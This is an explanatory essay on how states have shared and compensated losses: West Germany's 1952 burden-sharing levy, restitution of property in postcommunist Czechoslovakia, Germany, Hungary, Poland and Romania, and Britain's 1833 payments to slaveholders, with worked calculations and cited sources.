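Most of the levy money went to refugees and to people who had lost homes or businesses to bombing. The refugees were Germans who had fled or been driven out of the lands east of the new border and other parts of Eastern Europe, and they had usually lost everything. About one inhabitant in five was a refugee from the East, and bombs had destroyed over 20 percent of housing, according to *Eine Vermögensabgabe ist keine gute Idee!* (2023), an article that opposes repeating the levy.

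Recipients could get a pension if they were too old or ill to work, a grant to replace furniture, or a loan to build a house or start a business. They also got compensation for lost property, at a lower rate for larger losses. Someone who had lost a cottage might recover most of its assessed value, while someone who had lost a great estate might recover a few percent.

Savers were the last to receive compensation. In 1953 the Bundestag's committee put forward a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Milderung von Härten der Währungsreform* (1953), to compensate people from the same fund for what their old savings had lost in the conversion. The resulting law raised the total return to 20 percent for savings that dated from before 1940. If the first family's 10,000 marks were that old, it would have ended up with around 2,000, still far less than its neighbours with the house.

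### Why parliament passed it

The expellees, as West Germans called the refugees from the East, could vote and organized quickly. In July 1950 a new party for them won 23 percent of the vote in Schleswig-Holstein, a northern state where they made up about a third of the population. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats had reason to fear losing them for good. Expellees also bargained within the governing parties, and tens of thousands demonstrated in Bonn while parliament debated the bill.

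The claimants' numbers alone may not explain the result. In his later book *Shouldering the Burdens of Defeat* (1999), Hughes emphasises that they asked for justice rather than charity. They argued that the whole nation had started and lost the war, but chance had decided whose house burned down and whose farm ended up in Poland. Conservatives who believed in property rights found this hard to answer because the claimants had been property owners too.

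The claimants disagreed about what justice required. Middle-class expellees wanted compensation in proportion to what they had lost, which would have restored something like the old social order, while Social Democrats preferred to pay according to need. The sliding scale and the mixture of pensions, loans and compensation were a compromise between these positions.

The owners who paid the levy had more time to defend themselves than the savers had in June 1948, and they got generous terms. They kept their farms and firms, along with full control of them. A 50 percent stock levy, such as the one proposed in the US Senate for AI companies, would instead transfer part of the ownership.

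### What thirty years did to the bill

Taking half of everyone's property at once would hardly have been possible, because owners would have had to sell houses and factories to raise the money, and too few people had money to buy them. Instalments allowed owners to pay out of income.

The instalments also got lighter. Consider an owner with 100,000 marks of assets in 1948, who owes 50,000. The actual terms varied with the type of property, so assume interest of 4 percent and thirty equal yearly payments. Each payment *P* must satisfy

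50,000 = *P* × (1 − 1.04⁻³⁰) / 0.04,

which gives about 2,890 marks, close to the 3 percent a year under the emergency law.

If the owner's assets earn 5 percent a year, or 5,000 marks, the first payment takes 58 percent of that income. But according to the historian Spicka, West Germany's output grew by 67 percent in real terms between 1948 and 1952 and then by 7.6 percent a year until 1958. By 1958 it was about 2.6 times as large as in 1948 (1.67 × 1.076⁶). If the owner's assets and income grew at the same pace, the payment would take 35 percent of the income in 1952 and 22 percent in 1958. After ten payments he would still owe about 39,000 marks, but the debt would have fallen from 50 percent of his assets to 15 percent.

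Inflation helped him further, because the payments were fixed in marks. At 3 percent a year, roughly the West German average over the period, the thirtieth payment was worth about 42 percent as much as the first. In the first quarter of 1979, when the last regular instalments fell due, the equalization levies together brought in 207 million marks, about a quarter of one percent of what ordinary taxes raised. Some owners had paid off their debt early, so this figure understates the burden of the instalments, but it is still a tiny sum for a levy on half the country's private assets.

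Landlords' incomes lagged behind manufacturers' because the government continued to control rents after 1948. The levy lasted thirty years, which gave those who paid it a long time to lobby against it. Farmers asked for relief, and in the early 1970s the Bundestag received a bill, the *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lastenausgleichsgesetzes*, that would exempt farm and forest property from all instalments starting in January 1972.

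The fixed assessment date also helped growth. An owner who doubled his firm after 1948 owed nothing more, so the levy didn't discourage him from expanding. An annual wealth tax would have taken part of every gain. But the fixed date meant that claimants shared in the economic miracle only when parliament chose to increase their benefits. The faster an economy grows, the smaller a levy fixed in money becomes relative to owners' wealth. To avoid that, a government has to take shares in firms or tie the instalments to output.

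### Did it make wealth more equal?

The richest 1 percent of Germans owned close to 50 percent of all wealth in 1895 and own 26 percent today, according to *Wealth and Its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2024). Nearly all of the fall came between 1914 and 1952. An earlier version, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (2022), identifies the period between the wars and the taxation of wealth after the Second World War as the two great equalizers of the twentieth century.

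That is good evidence that the levy was important, but it can't show how much of the fall the levy caused. Between 1914 and 1952 Germany also lost two wars and went through hyperinflation, bombing and the loss of its eastern lands with their great estates. The conversion of 1948 may even have made wealth more concentrated, since ordinary savers held more of their wealth in money than rich people, who held more in firms.

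The size of the effect also depends on how one treats the unpaid instalments. If the top 1 percent held 40 of every 100 marks and immediately paid half of that to people outside their group, their share would fall to 20 percent. Subtracting the whole debt from their wealth in 1952 also gives a large, immediate drop. But the owners paid over decades, mostly out of growing profits, so the levy had a smaller effect on what they could spend or control.

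The poorer half's share of wealth has halved since 1990, while business owners at the top and middle-class homeowners have made large capital gains.

### Why most capital levies fail

The German levy was a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth. The poor reputation of such levies comes largely from Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989). Eichengreen explains that, in theory, a capital levy does not discourage saving, because the wealth already exists. This holds only if owners believe the tax won't return, which they might if it follows a rare disaster that the government did not choose, such as a war.

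In practice, parliaments take too long to pass a levy. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of a 40 percent levy stands to lose 20 percent of his wealth on average. If he can move it abroad or hide it at a cost of 5 percent, he will do so while legislators are still debating. By the time the law passes, the tax falls mainly on people who couldn't move or hide their wealth. Several European countries tried or debated levies after the First World War, and Eichengreen finds that they mostly raised little or came to nothing.

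Eichengreen's exception was Japan. In February 1946 the government froze bank deposits and made people hand in their old banknotes, which showed officials how much money each person had. It then taxed wealth held on 3 March 1946, at rates that rose from 25 percent on household wealth above 100,000 yen to 90 percent on the largest fortunes. Many rich families paid by giving up houses and land. *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*, from Japan's Ministry of Finance, reports that the war had already destroyed a quarter of the country's assets. Eichengreen thought the levy succeeded because the occupation had suspended much of the normal democratic process. If he was right, a levy would have little hope of succeeding in a working democracy.

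But his survey mostly ignores levies after the Second World War except Japan's, as O'Donovan points out in *One-off wealth taxes* (2021). The International Monetary Fund relied on the survey in 2013 when it concluded that levies had usually failed to reduce public debt, because delay gave people time to avoid them and move capital abroad. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of France's 1945 levy, agrees with O'Donovan and notes that West Germany's levy is among the missing cases.

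West Germany's levy does not fit Eichengreen's explanation well, because an elected parliament passed it after four years of argument. The delay did little damage because the law taxed what people had owned in June 1948, so selling a factory in 1951 did not reduce the owner's levy. Much of the wealth was land and buildings, currency controls made it difficult to send money abroad, and the conversion had forced everyone to declare their cash and bank balances. Japan shared most of these conditions. They suggest that what matters is setting the assessment date and stopping people from moving or hiding wealth before the debate starts. An occupying army makes this easier, but a parliament could also do it.

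Instalments are a less general solution. Germany's 1919 levy, with rates of up to 65 percent, also let owners pay over decades, but the hyperinflation of 1923 made the remaining payments worthless. The same design worked after 1952 because inflation stayed low enough for the payments to be worth collecting, and growth made them easy to pay.

In 2020 the research institute DIW Berlin studied a proposal from the party Die Linke for a levy to meet the costs of the pandemic, payable over twenty years and modelled on the 1952 levy. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because owners today can move financial assets much faster than owners in 1948 could move factories. It would also be harder to persuade people that the levy was a response to shared misfortune, since in 1952 most of those who paid could see nearby what had happened to those who received the money.

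## Returning property to former owners after 1989

West Germany's burden-sharing law of 1952 compensated people for fairly recent losses. After communist rule ended, governments in Central and Eastern Europe addressed losses that were often forty years old or more. Restitution returns confiscated property, or its value, to former owners or their heirs. A land reform gives a field to whoever farms it now, whereas restitution gives it to whoever held the title on some past date, so the choice of date can determine who gets the field.

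In a hypothetical case, the Nazis seize a house in Prague from a Jewish family in 1941 and sell it to a German official. In 1945 the Czechoslovak state confiscates it from him and sells it to a Czech shopkeeper, and in 1950 the communist state takes it from the shopkeeper. A tenant has lived there since 1970. If a restitution law covers everything taken since 1938, the Jewish family has the first claim. If it starts in 1945, the German official's heirs have the first claim. If it starts in 1948, the shopkeeper's children get the house. Without any law, the state keeps it or sells it to the tenant.

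Governments also had to decide who could claim and what they would get. Their answers varied widely, according to a survey of national laws in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Maria Atanasiu and Others v. Romania* (2010). Many countries accepted claims only from citizens. Albania and Estonia gave former owners less than a year to apply, and Georgia passed no restitution law.

| Country | Takings covered | What claimants could get |
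|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 25 February 1948 to 1 January 1990 | The property itself where possible, otherwise payment |
| East Germany | 1933–45 and 1949–90, but not 1945–49 | The property itself, unless an investor had priority |
| Hungary | From June 1949, later from May 1939 | Tradable vouchers, at a lower rate for larger losses |
| Poland | No general law | 20 percent of value for one group; for others, a lawsuit |
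| Romania | Farmland taken in collectivization; buildings taken from 1945 to 1989 | The property itself or, on paper, its full market value |

### Czechoslovakia's cutoff date

Czechoslovakia's first restitution law, from 1990, returned mainly smaller urban property. Claimants had until 30 April 1991, or in some cases 31 August, and anyone who missed the deadline permanently lost the right to claim, according to the Library of Congress. Two laws from 1991 dealt with most other buildings and with farmland. They covered property taken since 25 February 1948, the day the communists gained full control of the government.

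That cutoff date left out the Germans whom Czechoslovakia had expropriated and expelled after the war. In *The Rural Contribution to Emigration in 1990s Romania*, the anthropologist Katherine Verdery writes that about two million Sudeten Germans had already lost their property by then, and that their land made up a quarter of the country. A cutoff three years earlier would have reopened the question of who owned all that land. Most Hungarians were excluded too, although *Collective Guilt in Central Europe after WWII and Now* mentions an older decree that still let Hungarian owners in Slovakia recover up to 50 hectares.

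Parliament knew that it was leaving some injustices unremedied. In the preamble to one of the 1991 laws, quoted in *Restitution of Jewish Property in the Czech Republic* (2018), it acknowledged "injustices to citizens of German and Hungarian nationality" and added that they could never be fully remedied. Verdery argues that politicians across the region picked dates that excluded ethnic minorities with few votes. The Sudeten Germans are a good example. They had helped win the levy of 1952 as voters in West Germany, but they got nothing from Prague, where they had no vote.

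Czechoslovakia's main law for returning buildings required claimants to be citizens living permanently in the country, which excluded many of those who had fled the regime that took their property. The Czech Constitutional Court struck down the residence condition in 1994 but kept the citizenship condition, which the UN Human Rights Committee repeatedly found discriminatory.

The cutoff date also excluded many Jewish families. The Nazis had taken their property before 1945, and postwar Czechoslovak law entitled the families to its return. But officials delayed the cases until the communists took over in 1948 and ended the proceedings, according to JTA's *Czech Parliament Passes Legislation to Return Property Confiscated in WWII*. A 1994 amendment allowed these claims. JTA reported that only 100 to 200 people would qualify, mostly heirs.

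A group that small cost the state very little. Deputies were more worried about setting a precedent for claims by the Catholic Church, which had owned large forests and farms. The 1991 land law banned the transfer of former church property until parliament decided what to do with it, which took 21 years. Until then, towns could not sell or properly develop the church land they held. The 2012 settlement returned property worth about 75 billion crowns to churches and religious communities and promised them another 59 billion in cash over thirty years, while the state gradually stopped paying the clergy.

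### East Germany's rule of return before compensation

Dostal explains in *Between Individual Justice and Mass Claims Proceedings* that former owners in Germany were normally to get the property itself back, with compensation only as a fallback. The scheme covered property taken by the Nazis from people they persecuted and by the East German state from 1949 onwards. The main exception was property seized under Soviet occupation between 1945 and 1949, through land reform or other measures.

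A family that lost a shop to the Nazis in 1938 could therefore ask for it back. So could a family that lost a workshop to East Germany in 1972, but not one whose estate was taken in the land reform of 1946. The West German government said the Soviet Union had made this exclusion a condition of reunification. Former owners disputed that, but Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the government's account in 1991, and in 2005 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint about the modest compensation they had received instead. The exclusion kept much farmland in state hands, and the federal government later leased and sold it.

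In the state of Brandenburg alone, people had claimed 624,310 plots by September 2018, according to kleineAnfragen's *Restitutionsansprüche in Brandenburg*, which publishes the state government's answer to a parliamentary question. That is about one plot for every four inhabitants, though a single family could claim several. The figure excludes claims relating to the Nazi period that a federal office had handled since 2004.

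A claim could take years because officials first had to establish who had owned the property and who had inherited it. The German Lost Art Foundation describes how claimants, archives and several levels of property office had to work this out together. Until they did, the holder of a claimed building generally could not sell it or grant a long lease. A town might have a buyer for an empty factory, but the buyer could not get a secure title, and a bank would not lend against a building that might soon belong to someone else.

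Parliament responded in March 1991 with a law to remove obstacles to investment and expanded it in July 1992. The holder of a claimed property could sell it to an investor who promised to create jobs or housing. A former owner who won the claim received the proceeds, or the market value if that was higher. Former owners could also propose their own investments.

It is hard to tell how much investment the original rule blocked. East German wages were rising fast and firms were losing their customers in the east, so investors had other reasons to stay away. Still, legislators who strongly favoured returning property had to weaken the rule within six months of passing it, which suggests that the problem was serious.

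### Hungary's sliding scale

Hungary mostly compensated former owners rather than returning their property. One of the governing parties wanted to return farmland to its former owners but give other former owners only money. In 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that this would discriminate between the two groups. The state instead issued compensation bonds under *Act XXV of 1991 on partial compensation* (FAO, 1991). People could exchange the bonds for state assets, shares or farmland, and could also sell them, unlike the points in the Czechoslovak auction.

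At first the law covered only property taken after 8 June 1949. Verdery points out that this again excluded Jews and Germans, but a second act in 1992 extended the coverage back to May 1939.

Compensation fell steeply as the loss grew:

| Assessed loss in forints | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Up to 200,000 | The full amount |
| 200,000 to 300,000 | 200,000, plus 50 percent of the part above 200,000 |
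| 300,000 to 500,000 | 250,000, plus 30 percent of the part above 300,000 |
| Over 500,000 | 310,000, plus 10 percent of the part above 500,000, up to 5 million in total |

Suppose a family had lost land that the old register valued at 647.3 gold crowns, a measure of the income a field could produce. The law counted each gold crown as 1,000 forints, so the assessed loss was 647,300 forints. The first 500,000 brought 310,000 forints in compensation, and the other 147,300 brought 14,730, for a total of 324,730. Under the implementing decree, officials rounded this to the nearest thousand and gave the family vouchers for 325,000 forints, about half of its assessed loss. A family that had lost 150,000 forints got vouchers for the full amount, while one that had lost 10 million got 1.26 million, or 13 percent.

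An auction determined how much land those vouchers could buy. Bidding for a cooperative's land opened at 3,000 forints per gold crown, and the price could drop to 500 if nobody bid. The family could buy back a sixth of the land it had lost at the opening price, or slightly more than it had owned at the lowest price. *Compensation or restitution?* (1995) suggests that the scheme may have met its social goals, but finds that the auction prices were unreliable and the land market was largely dysfunctional.

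The scale resembles those in Korea and West Germany, where large owners also recovered the smallest fraction. It kept the total bill manageable, and the government avoided paying cash by issuing vouchers that were claims on state property. Recipients bore the risk that the vouchers would lose value. Vouchers traded well below face value for much of the 1990s, so people who needed money quickly recovered even less than the scale provided.

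### Poland without a general law

Poland never passed a general restitution law. The main exception was for people who had left property behind east of the Bug River when the border moved after the war. They could claim up to 20 percent of its present value, either in cash or as a discount on state property sold at auction.

Everyone else had to challenge the original confiscation. Typically, an heir asked an official or a court to declare that a confiscation order from, say, 1950 had violated the law in force at the time. If the order was invalid, the state had never legally owned the property. This favoured people with good lawyers and surviving documents, and it attracted speculators. In Warsaw, dealers bought old claims cheaply from heirs and used them to take over apartment buildings whose tenants often did not know that anyone else had a claim. A 2016 scandal over these deals led to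 arrests and a government commission.

In 2021 parliament largely closed this route. Mondaq's *Crucial amendment to the Polish Code of Administrative Proceedings* summarises the new limits, which took effect on 16 September. An administrative decision can no longer be declared invalid more than ten years after it was issued, and after thirty years nobody can start a case. Pending cases about decisions more than thirty years old ended automatically. Communist rule ended in 1989, so even the regime's last confiscation orders were already past the thirty-year limit.

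The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement on amended Code of Administrative Procedure* (2021) says the government had no choice, because the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2015 that challenges to old decisions needed a time limit. But codozasady.pl's *The amendment to the Administrative Procedure Code of 11 August 2021* argues that parliament went further than the ruling required. After thirty years, an heir cannot even get an official finding that the old decision broke the law. Such a finding could support a claim for damages without taking the property from its present owner.

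Some claims may survive. KG Legal's *Compensation for property beyond the Bug River* reports that in February 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court told officials not to dismiss cases automatically if a family had applied decades ago and never received an answer. KG Legal is a law firm that could represent such families, so it has an interest in reading the decision optimistically.

### Romania's promise of full value

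Romania promised former owners more than its neighbours did. Successive laws returned more and more property, and from 2001 anyone who could not get a building back was entitled to its full market value. By 2010 the government had counted over two million claims and expected to need 21 billion euros, or 17.5 percent of annual GDP. It had paid about 84 million euros, less than half a percent of the 21 billion.

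In 1950 the state took a Bucharest building from Maria Atanasiu's husband. He applied for its return in 1996 and died that October without an answer. A 1995 law let tenants buy the flats they lived in, and most of the building's nine flats were soon sold. The family sued flat by flat and won final judgments for seven of them because the courts found that the nationalization had been illegal. For another flat, an appeal court held that the same nationalization had been legal, and the buyers kept the flat.

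In her case, the European Court of Human Rights issued a pilot judgment, which deals with a problem behind many similar complaints. It ordered Romania to fix the system within 18 months. The judges thought the main cause of the problem was that the laws had come to cover almost all nationalised buildings and land without capping compensation. The Romanian government told them that the state had "become a victim of its own good intentions". The judges suggested a cap and payment by instalments.

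Administrative problems made things worse. At first, the central board that set compensation handled files in random order. By May 2010 it had decided 21,260 of 68,355 cases, and fewer than 4,000 people had been paid any cash. Others were supposed to get shares in a state investment fund, but the fund was still not listed on the stock exchange five years after the law had called for it. The Court awarded 65,000 euros to Atanasiu, who was by then about 98, and her daughter.

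The European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Văleanu and Others v. Romania* (2022) that a new Romanian law in 2013 had not solved the problem. One man's family had won the right to half a hectare of forest in 1995. He had to sue again in 2018, and in 2021 a court ordered officials to hand over the same land, though the ruling could still be appealed. Other claimants received compensation, but it was based on 2013 prices, which they said made it almost worthless.

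Romania has since tied compensation to more recent property values. The Council of Europe's *Romania* (2025) reported in December that the committee overseeing the Court's judgments would keep supervising the system, 15 years after the pilot judgment. However, the Romanian Government says its compensation commission completed 6,939 files in 2024.

Hungary promised former owners much less than Romania did, but it paid sooner. Romanian law was better on paper for an owner with a large claim, although Hungarian owners actually received vouchers and could sell them.

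### Land without a tractor

Verdery did fieldwork in Aurel Vlaicu, a village in Transylvania, to study what happened to people who did get their land back. A 1991 law had dissolved Romania's collective farms and returned up to ten hectares to each former owner. Nationwide, officials accepted 4.9 million claims covering two-thirds of the country's farmland.

Local officials had great power over these claims. Mayors headed the commune and village land commissions, which decided who had owned what. Claimants had 30 days, later extended to 45, to produce land records and family certificates, but the commissions had no binding deadline, and the law set no penalty for unfair decisions. By the end of 2001, officials had issued barely 70 percent of final titles, and some villages in Verdery's research area had received none. The law led to more than a million court cases. *Neoliberal Transformations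 of the Romanian Agrarian Landscape* also found that local officials had both the power and the incentive to block the return of land and forest.

Even an undisputed title was often worth little. The average owner got 2.2 hectares of arable land, split into four to eight pieces. More than half of the new owners were over 65, and 43 percent lived in towns. In a 1991 World Bank survey, only 9 percent had some kind of tractor and 12 percent had a plough.

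The people who had run socialist agriculture were in a much better position. State farms, which worked 30 percent of the land, stayed intact at first. Their managers knew the directors of the state agricultural bank and had buildings and machines to offer as security, so they got most of the subsidised credit. By late 1998 the former agricultural elite had received 11 trillion lei, twice the agriculture ministry's budget for that year. Small farmers could not borrow against their land, and few would risk their houses as security. A state monopoly controlled grain storage and bought grain at the low official price. Some villagers complained that officials would recognise their land claims only if they joined a new cooperative, often run by the old managers.

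This capture was unusual because the insiders controlled the titles, credit and machines that owners needed to make a living from the land, and so did not need to own the land itself. By 2000, Verdery writes, most villagers in her area could no longer afford to work their fields, which cost more to farm than they brought in. In Aurel Vlaicu, 12 percent of households had someone working or married in western Europe. Families with land were somewhat more likely to have migrants than those without, perhaps because leaving cost money.

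Aurel Vlaicu is only one village, and Verdery warns that farming was harder in Transylvania than in southern and eastern Romania. But the national figures on machinery and credit suggest that many owners elsewhere in the country faced the same problem.

### Was it right to give property back?

Supporters of restitution argued that it would make the new property rights credible. If a government returns property that an earlier one stole, investors may trust it not to take theirs. Verdery reports that western advisers and many postcommunist leaders saw secure private property as essential to economic recovery.

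The evidence for this is weak. Poland had no general restitution law and still grew faster than its neighbours, but it had less farmland to return because private farmers worked 78 percent of the country's farmland under communism. Restitution made titles less certain for years in Germany and Romania, and the ban on transfers of Czech church land did the same for two decades. A short deadline limits this damage because buyers soon know which properties are free of claims, but it shuts out people who live abroad or need time to find their documents.

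The moral case is stronger. The state had taken these people's homes and farms, often as a punishment for belonging to the wrong class, and many of the victims were still alive. One declared aim of the Czechoslovak law on buildings was to prevent future injustice. Czech legislators gained little economically by letting in 100 or 200 Jewish claimants in 1994, so recognizing the wrong must have been a large part of their purpose. But a state can recognize a wrong without returning everything, as Hungary did with its capped payments.

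The most serious objection to restitution is that it gives nothing to people whose families never owned anything, even though they also lived under communism and often suffered from it. It restores the inequality of 1948 along with the property rights. Czechoslovakia softened this by also offering every adult a voucher book. Romania's land law was meant to set aside some land for villagers who had worked on the collective farms without bringing any land into them, but owners ran the village commissions and did not want to give up part of their share, so the landless received land in only some villages.

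Restitution can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 1967 a Czech couple named Pinc bought the forester's house they lived in from the state. In the 1990s Czech courts gave it to the former owners' son because the couple had paid less than the official valuation. They got back roughly what they had paid in 1967, which was far too little to buy another home. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour, saying that repairing old injuries must not create disproportionate new wrongs.

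## How Britain paid slaveholders to accept abolition

In 1833 Britain's Parliament promised to pay slaveholders in advance so that they would not resist abolition, whereas restitution compensated owners decades after a state had taken their property. The slaveholders owned more than 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean and the rest in Mauritius and at the Cape of Good Hope.

The Slavery Abolition Act became law on 28 August 1833 and ended legal slavery in most of the empire, though not in India, on 1 August 1834. The government paid slaveholders £20 million and gave them the right to several more years of unpaid work from the people they had enslaved, under a system called apprenticeship. The freed people received no money or land.

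### What apprenticeship meant

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) made every enslaved person aged six or over an apprentice of their former owner. Field workers had to serve until August 1840, and others, such as domestic servants, until August 1838. A field worker owed up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week, about three-quarters of the working week according to King's Collections, a King's College London site. The employer had to provide food, clothing and lodging, as under slavery, and could sell the apprentice's remaining years of labour as long as this did not split up a family.

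Apprentices could buy their freedom early at an officially appraised price, even if their employer objected. A field worker who did this in 1836 would have been paying an employer whom taxpayers were already compensating. Children under six were free, but a magistrate could bind a destitute child to the mother's employer until the age of 21.

Antigua and Bermuda skipped apprenticeship. In Antigua the plantations held nearly all the farmland, so planters could expect freed people to keep working for them. Elsewhere many apprentices went on strike, and magistrates had some of them flogged. Under pressure from British campaigners and the government in London, the colonial legislatures ended apprenticeship on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

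Freed people without land depended on whoever would hire them. Cazzola's *There Is in the Great Big Law Too Much Bad Little Law* describes how new labour laws in the West Indies promoted a free labour market while restricting what workers could do in it. Planters also recruited workers from abroad, bringing in more than half a million people on fixed-term contracts between 1834 and the First World War, according to Green's *Emancipation to Indenture*.

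### How the commissioners divided the money

The £20 million was about 40 percent of what the British state spent in 1833. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin, 1973) puts it at about a twentieth of national product. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) puts its modern equivalent at £2.4 billion when adjusted for prices, £17 billion when adjusted for incomes, and over £100 billion when adjusted for the size of the economy per person.

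Commissioners in London first split the money among nineteen colonies. For each colony they multiplied the number of registered slaves by the average price at which slaves had sold there from 1823 to 1830. A colony's share was

£20 million × (its number × its average price) / (the sum of these products for all nineteen colonies).

The results for three colonies follow from figures in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, a Bank of England working paper by Anson and Bennett (2022).

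| Colony | Enslaved people | Average price | Compensation per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape of Good Hope | 38,427 | £73.50 | £32.46 |
| Mauritius | 68,613 | £69.71 | £30.79 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | £31.81 | About £14 |

Owners at the Cape and in Mauritius were therefore due 44 percent of the official value. Anson and Bennett list £165,143 as the Virgin Islands' allocation, but that is the number of people times the average price, so the Virgin Islands figure used here is 44 percent of that amount. With this lower figure, the three allocations add up to almost exactly the sum the government set aside for them.

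If £20 million was 44 percent of the commissioners' valuation, they valued all the enslaved people at about £45 million. Prices for enslaved people were higher in newer plantation colonies, where the soil was less exhausted, so owners there received more per person than owners in old colonies such as Barbados, where the payment was about £21 per person.

In each colony, the commissioners classed enslaved people by occupation and set an average value for each class. *When Cape Slavery Ended* (2020) analyses 37,412 individual valuations from the Cape. It also mentions an often-repeated estimate that Afrikaner owners there lost four-fifths of the value of their slaves. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a payment of 44 percent. Fees may explain part of the gap, or owners may have measured their loss against higher prices than the commissioners used.

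The Act also withheld the money from slaveholders in a colony until its legislature had passed laws to carry out abolition. Slaveholders in Barbados and the Virgin Islands waited longer because their legislatures were slow. The commissioners were supposed to deduct compensation for anyone a slaveholder had held illegally. The deducted money went toward the commission's expenses, and the people held illegally got none of it.

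### From a London office to the Bank of England

Anyone with a legal interest in an enslaved person could claim compensation, including mortgage lenders and people who received annuities from an estate. After the commissioners approved a claim, the Colonial Secretary validated it and the Treasury issued a warrant. Someone then had to pick up a certificate at the National Debt Office in the City of London and take it to the Bank of England to collect the money. Disputed awards went into a separate account until the commissioners or a court decided who should get them.

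Most owners overseas hired an agent in London to do this. Anson and Bennett transcribed an account holding £3.4 million, mainly for the three colonies in the table, and found that seven agents had collected more than half of it. The agents charged commission, and most were partners in banks and trading firms that already did business with the colonies.

Some agents had closer ties to the institutions that ran the compensation scheme. James Blyth served on the compensation commission in Mauritius while his brother and business partner in London collected 1,302 awards worth £336,898. Sir John Rae Reid collected £310,633 and was a director, then deputy governor and then governor of the Bank that paid it out. His firm had also owned 1,229 people in the Virgin Islands. The work was lucrative, but these agents probably didn't capture the process as insiders did in Russia, because the formula fixed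 each colony's total and the agents earned their money from fees charged to other owners.

### The loan that lasted until 2015

The government borrowed the £20 million, so it could pay a small amount of interest each year indefinitely instead of the whole sum at once. It raised £15 million through a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and gave slaveholders the other £5 million directly as new government stock, which paid 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, interest on the whole £20 million would have been £700,000 a year, or 1.4 percent of state spending in 1833.

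Britain had no income tax at the time and raised most of its revenue from duties on goods such as sugar, tea, tobacco and alcohol. Poor people, most of whom could not vote, therefore helped to pay the slaveholders whenever they bought these goods.

In February 2018 the Treasury tweeted that the loan was so large that Britain did not pay it off until 2015, and that living citizens had therefore helped to end the slave trade. The Jamaica Gleaner (2018) reported that Sir Hilary Beckles, chair of the Caribbean Community's reparations commission, called the British government hypocritical for paying off the loan while opposing reparations.

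The tweet also wrongly attributed the delay to the amount borrowed. Nine days earlier, in a letter published as HM Treasury's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2018), officials had explained that the delay was due to the type of bond. The state had issued bonds with no fixed repayment date, and over time it merged them with other debts. It redeemed the last of these merged bonds on 1 February 2015.

Nobody knows how much of the 1835 debt still existed by then. Full Fact notes that investors had chances to take their money back before 1927, and the Treasury has no record of how many did. The UK Debt Management Office's *Response to your Freedom of Information (FOI) request* (2018) confirms that the office's records do not distinguish this loan from others. Taxpayers in 2014 were paying interest on a bond that can be traced back to the loan, but perhaps very little of the original debt remained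 in it.

### Who got the money, and what they did with it

University College London's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* database covers about 40,000 claims and 47,000 people connected to them. Only about 3,000 of them lived in Britain, but they received roughly half of the compensation. John Gladstone, the father of a future prime minister, got more than £100,000.

Most awards were small. In the account that Anson and Bennett studied, almost half the payments were under £100 and nearly 90 percent were under £500. The largest was £14,466, for 474 enslaved people in Mauritius. In a press report republished by IBW21, the historian Nicholas Draper, who worked on the database, described "a feeding frenzy around the compensation" but stressed that the claimants included many ordinary men and women.

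Owners who received stock soon sold it. By 1844 they and the agents who had collected for them held almost none of the £3.4 million in stock. Anson and Bennett presume that owners needed cash urgently because many were probably in debt. Some of the money went straight to creditors, and some went into railways, trading firms and country houses.

### How much of the loss did owners recover?

Cash covered 44 percent of the official value, and apprenticeship covered part of the rest. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in 1974 that owners recovered almost all of their losses, about half through cash and nearly as much through apprenticeship.

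A simple calculation shows where a figure like this comes from. Suppose that an enslaved workforce brings its owner the same income every year without end, and that buyers expect a return of *r* a year. The first *n* years of income then make up this share of the price:

1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ.

Goldin uses a return of 10 percent for American slaveholding. At that rate, six years of unpaid labour are worth 44 percent of the price, and adding the cash brings the total to 88 percent. At 6 percent, the six years are worth only 30 percent. The 45-hour limit reduced the labour's value below these estimates. The estimates also assume that the workforce lasts forever. If it did not, the six years would be worth a larger share of the price, because the early years would account for more of the total value.

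Apprenticeship also ended early. At a 10 percent return, four years of it are worth 32 percent, which lowers the total to 76 percent. Fogel and Engerman's estimate therefore better reflects what owners could expect in 1833 than what they received.

AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans* gives a cruder version, in which the enslaved were worth £47 million, the Treasury paid £20 million and the enslaved worked off the remaining £27 million. This assumes that their labour was worth exactly £27 million. AAIHS, a society of historians of black intellectual life, adds that paying the full value would have bankrupted the Treasury. But at 3.5 percent, interest on £47 million would have been about £1.6 million a year, or 3.4 percent of state spending. Britain could probably have afforded that, even if lenders had demanded a somewhat higher rate for the larger loan.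 Parliament made the enslaved cover part of the compensation with their labour because that was politically easier than borrowing the full amount.

### Why an antislavery Parliament paid

The West India interest, a lobby of planters, merchants and colonial agents, had defended slavery in Parliament for decades before it lost much of its strength in about a year. In late December 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica began a revolt that up to 60,000 of them joined. Colonial troops crushed it within weeks, and courts had more than 300 rebels executed. Ministers came to fear that without emancipation Britain would lose the Caribbean to civil war, according to History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020).

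The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many "rotten boroughs", constituencies with so few voters that a patron could choose the MP. The West India interest lost dozens of allies as a result. Abolitionists got hundreds of candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and the election that winter produced the first House of Commons with a majority for abolishing slavery.

Historians still argue about the deeper cause of abolition. According to Ablan (2024), one camp credits a change in values, and another, following Eric Williams's 1944 work, credits economic interest. Ablan cites recent research that finds evidence of both and attributes the economic interest to people who did not own slaves.

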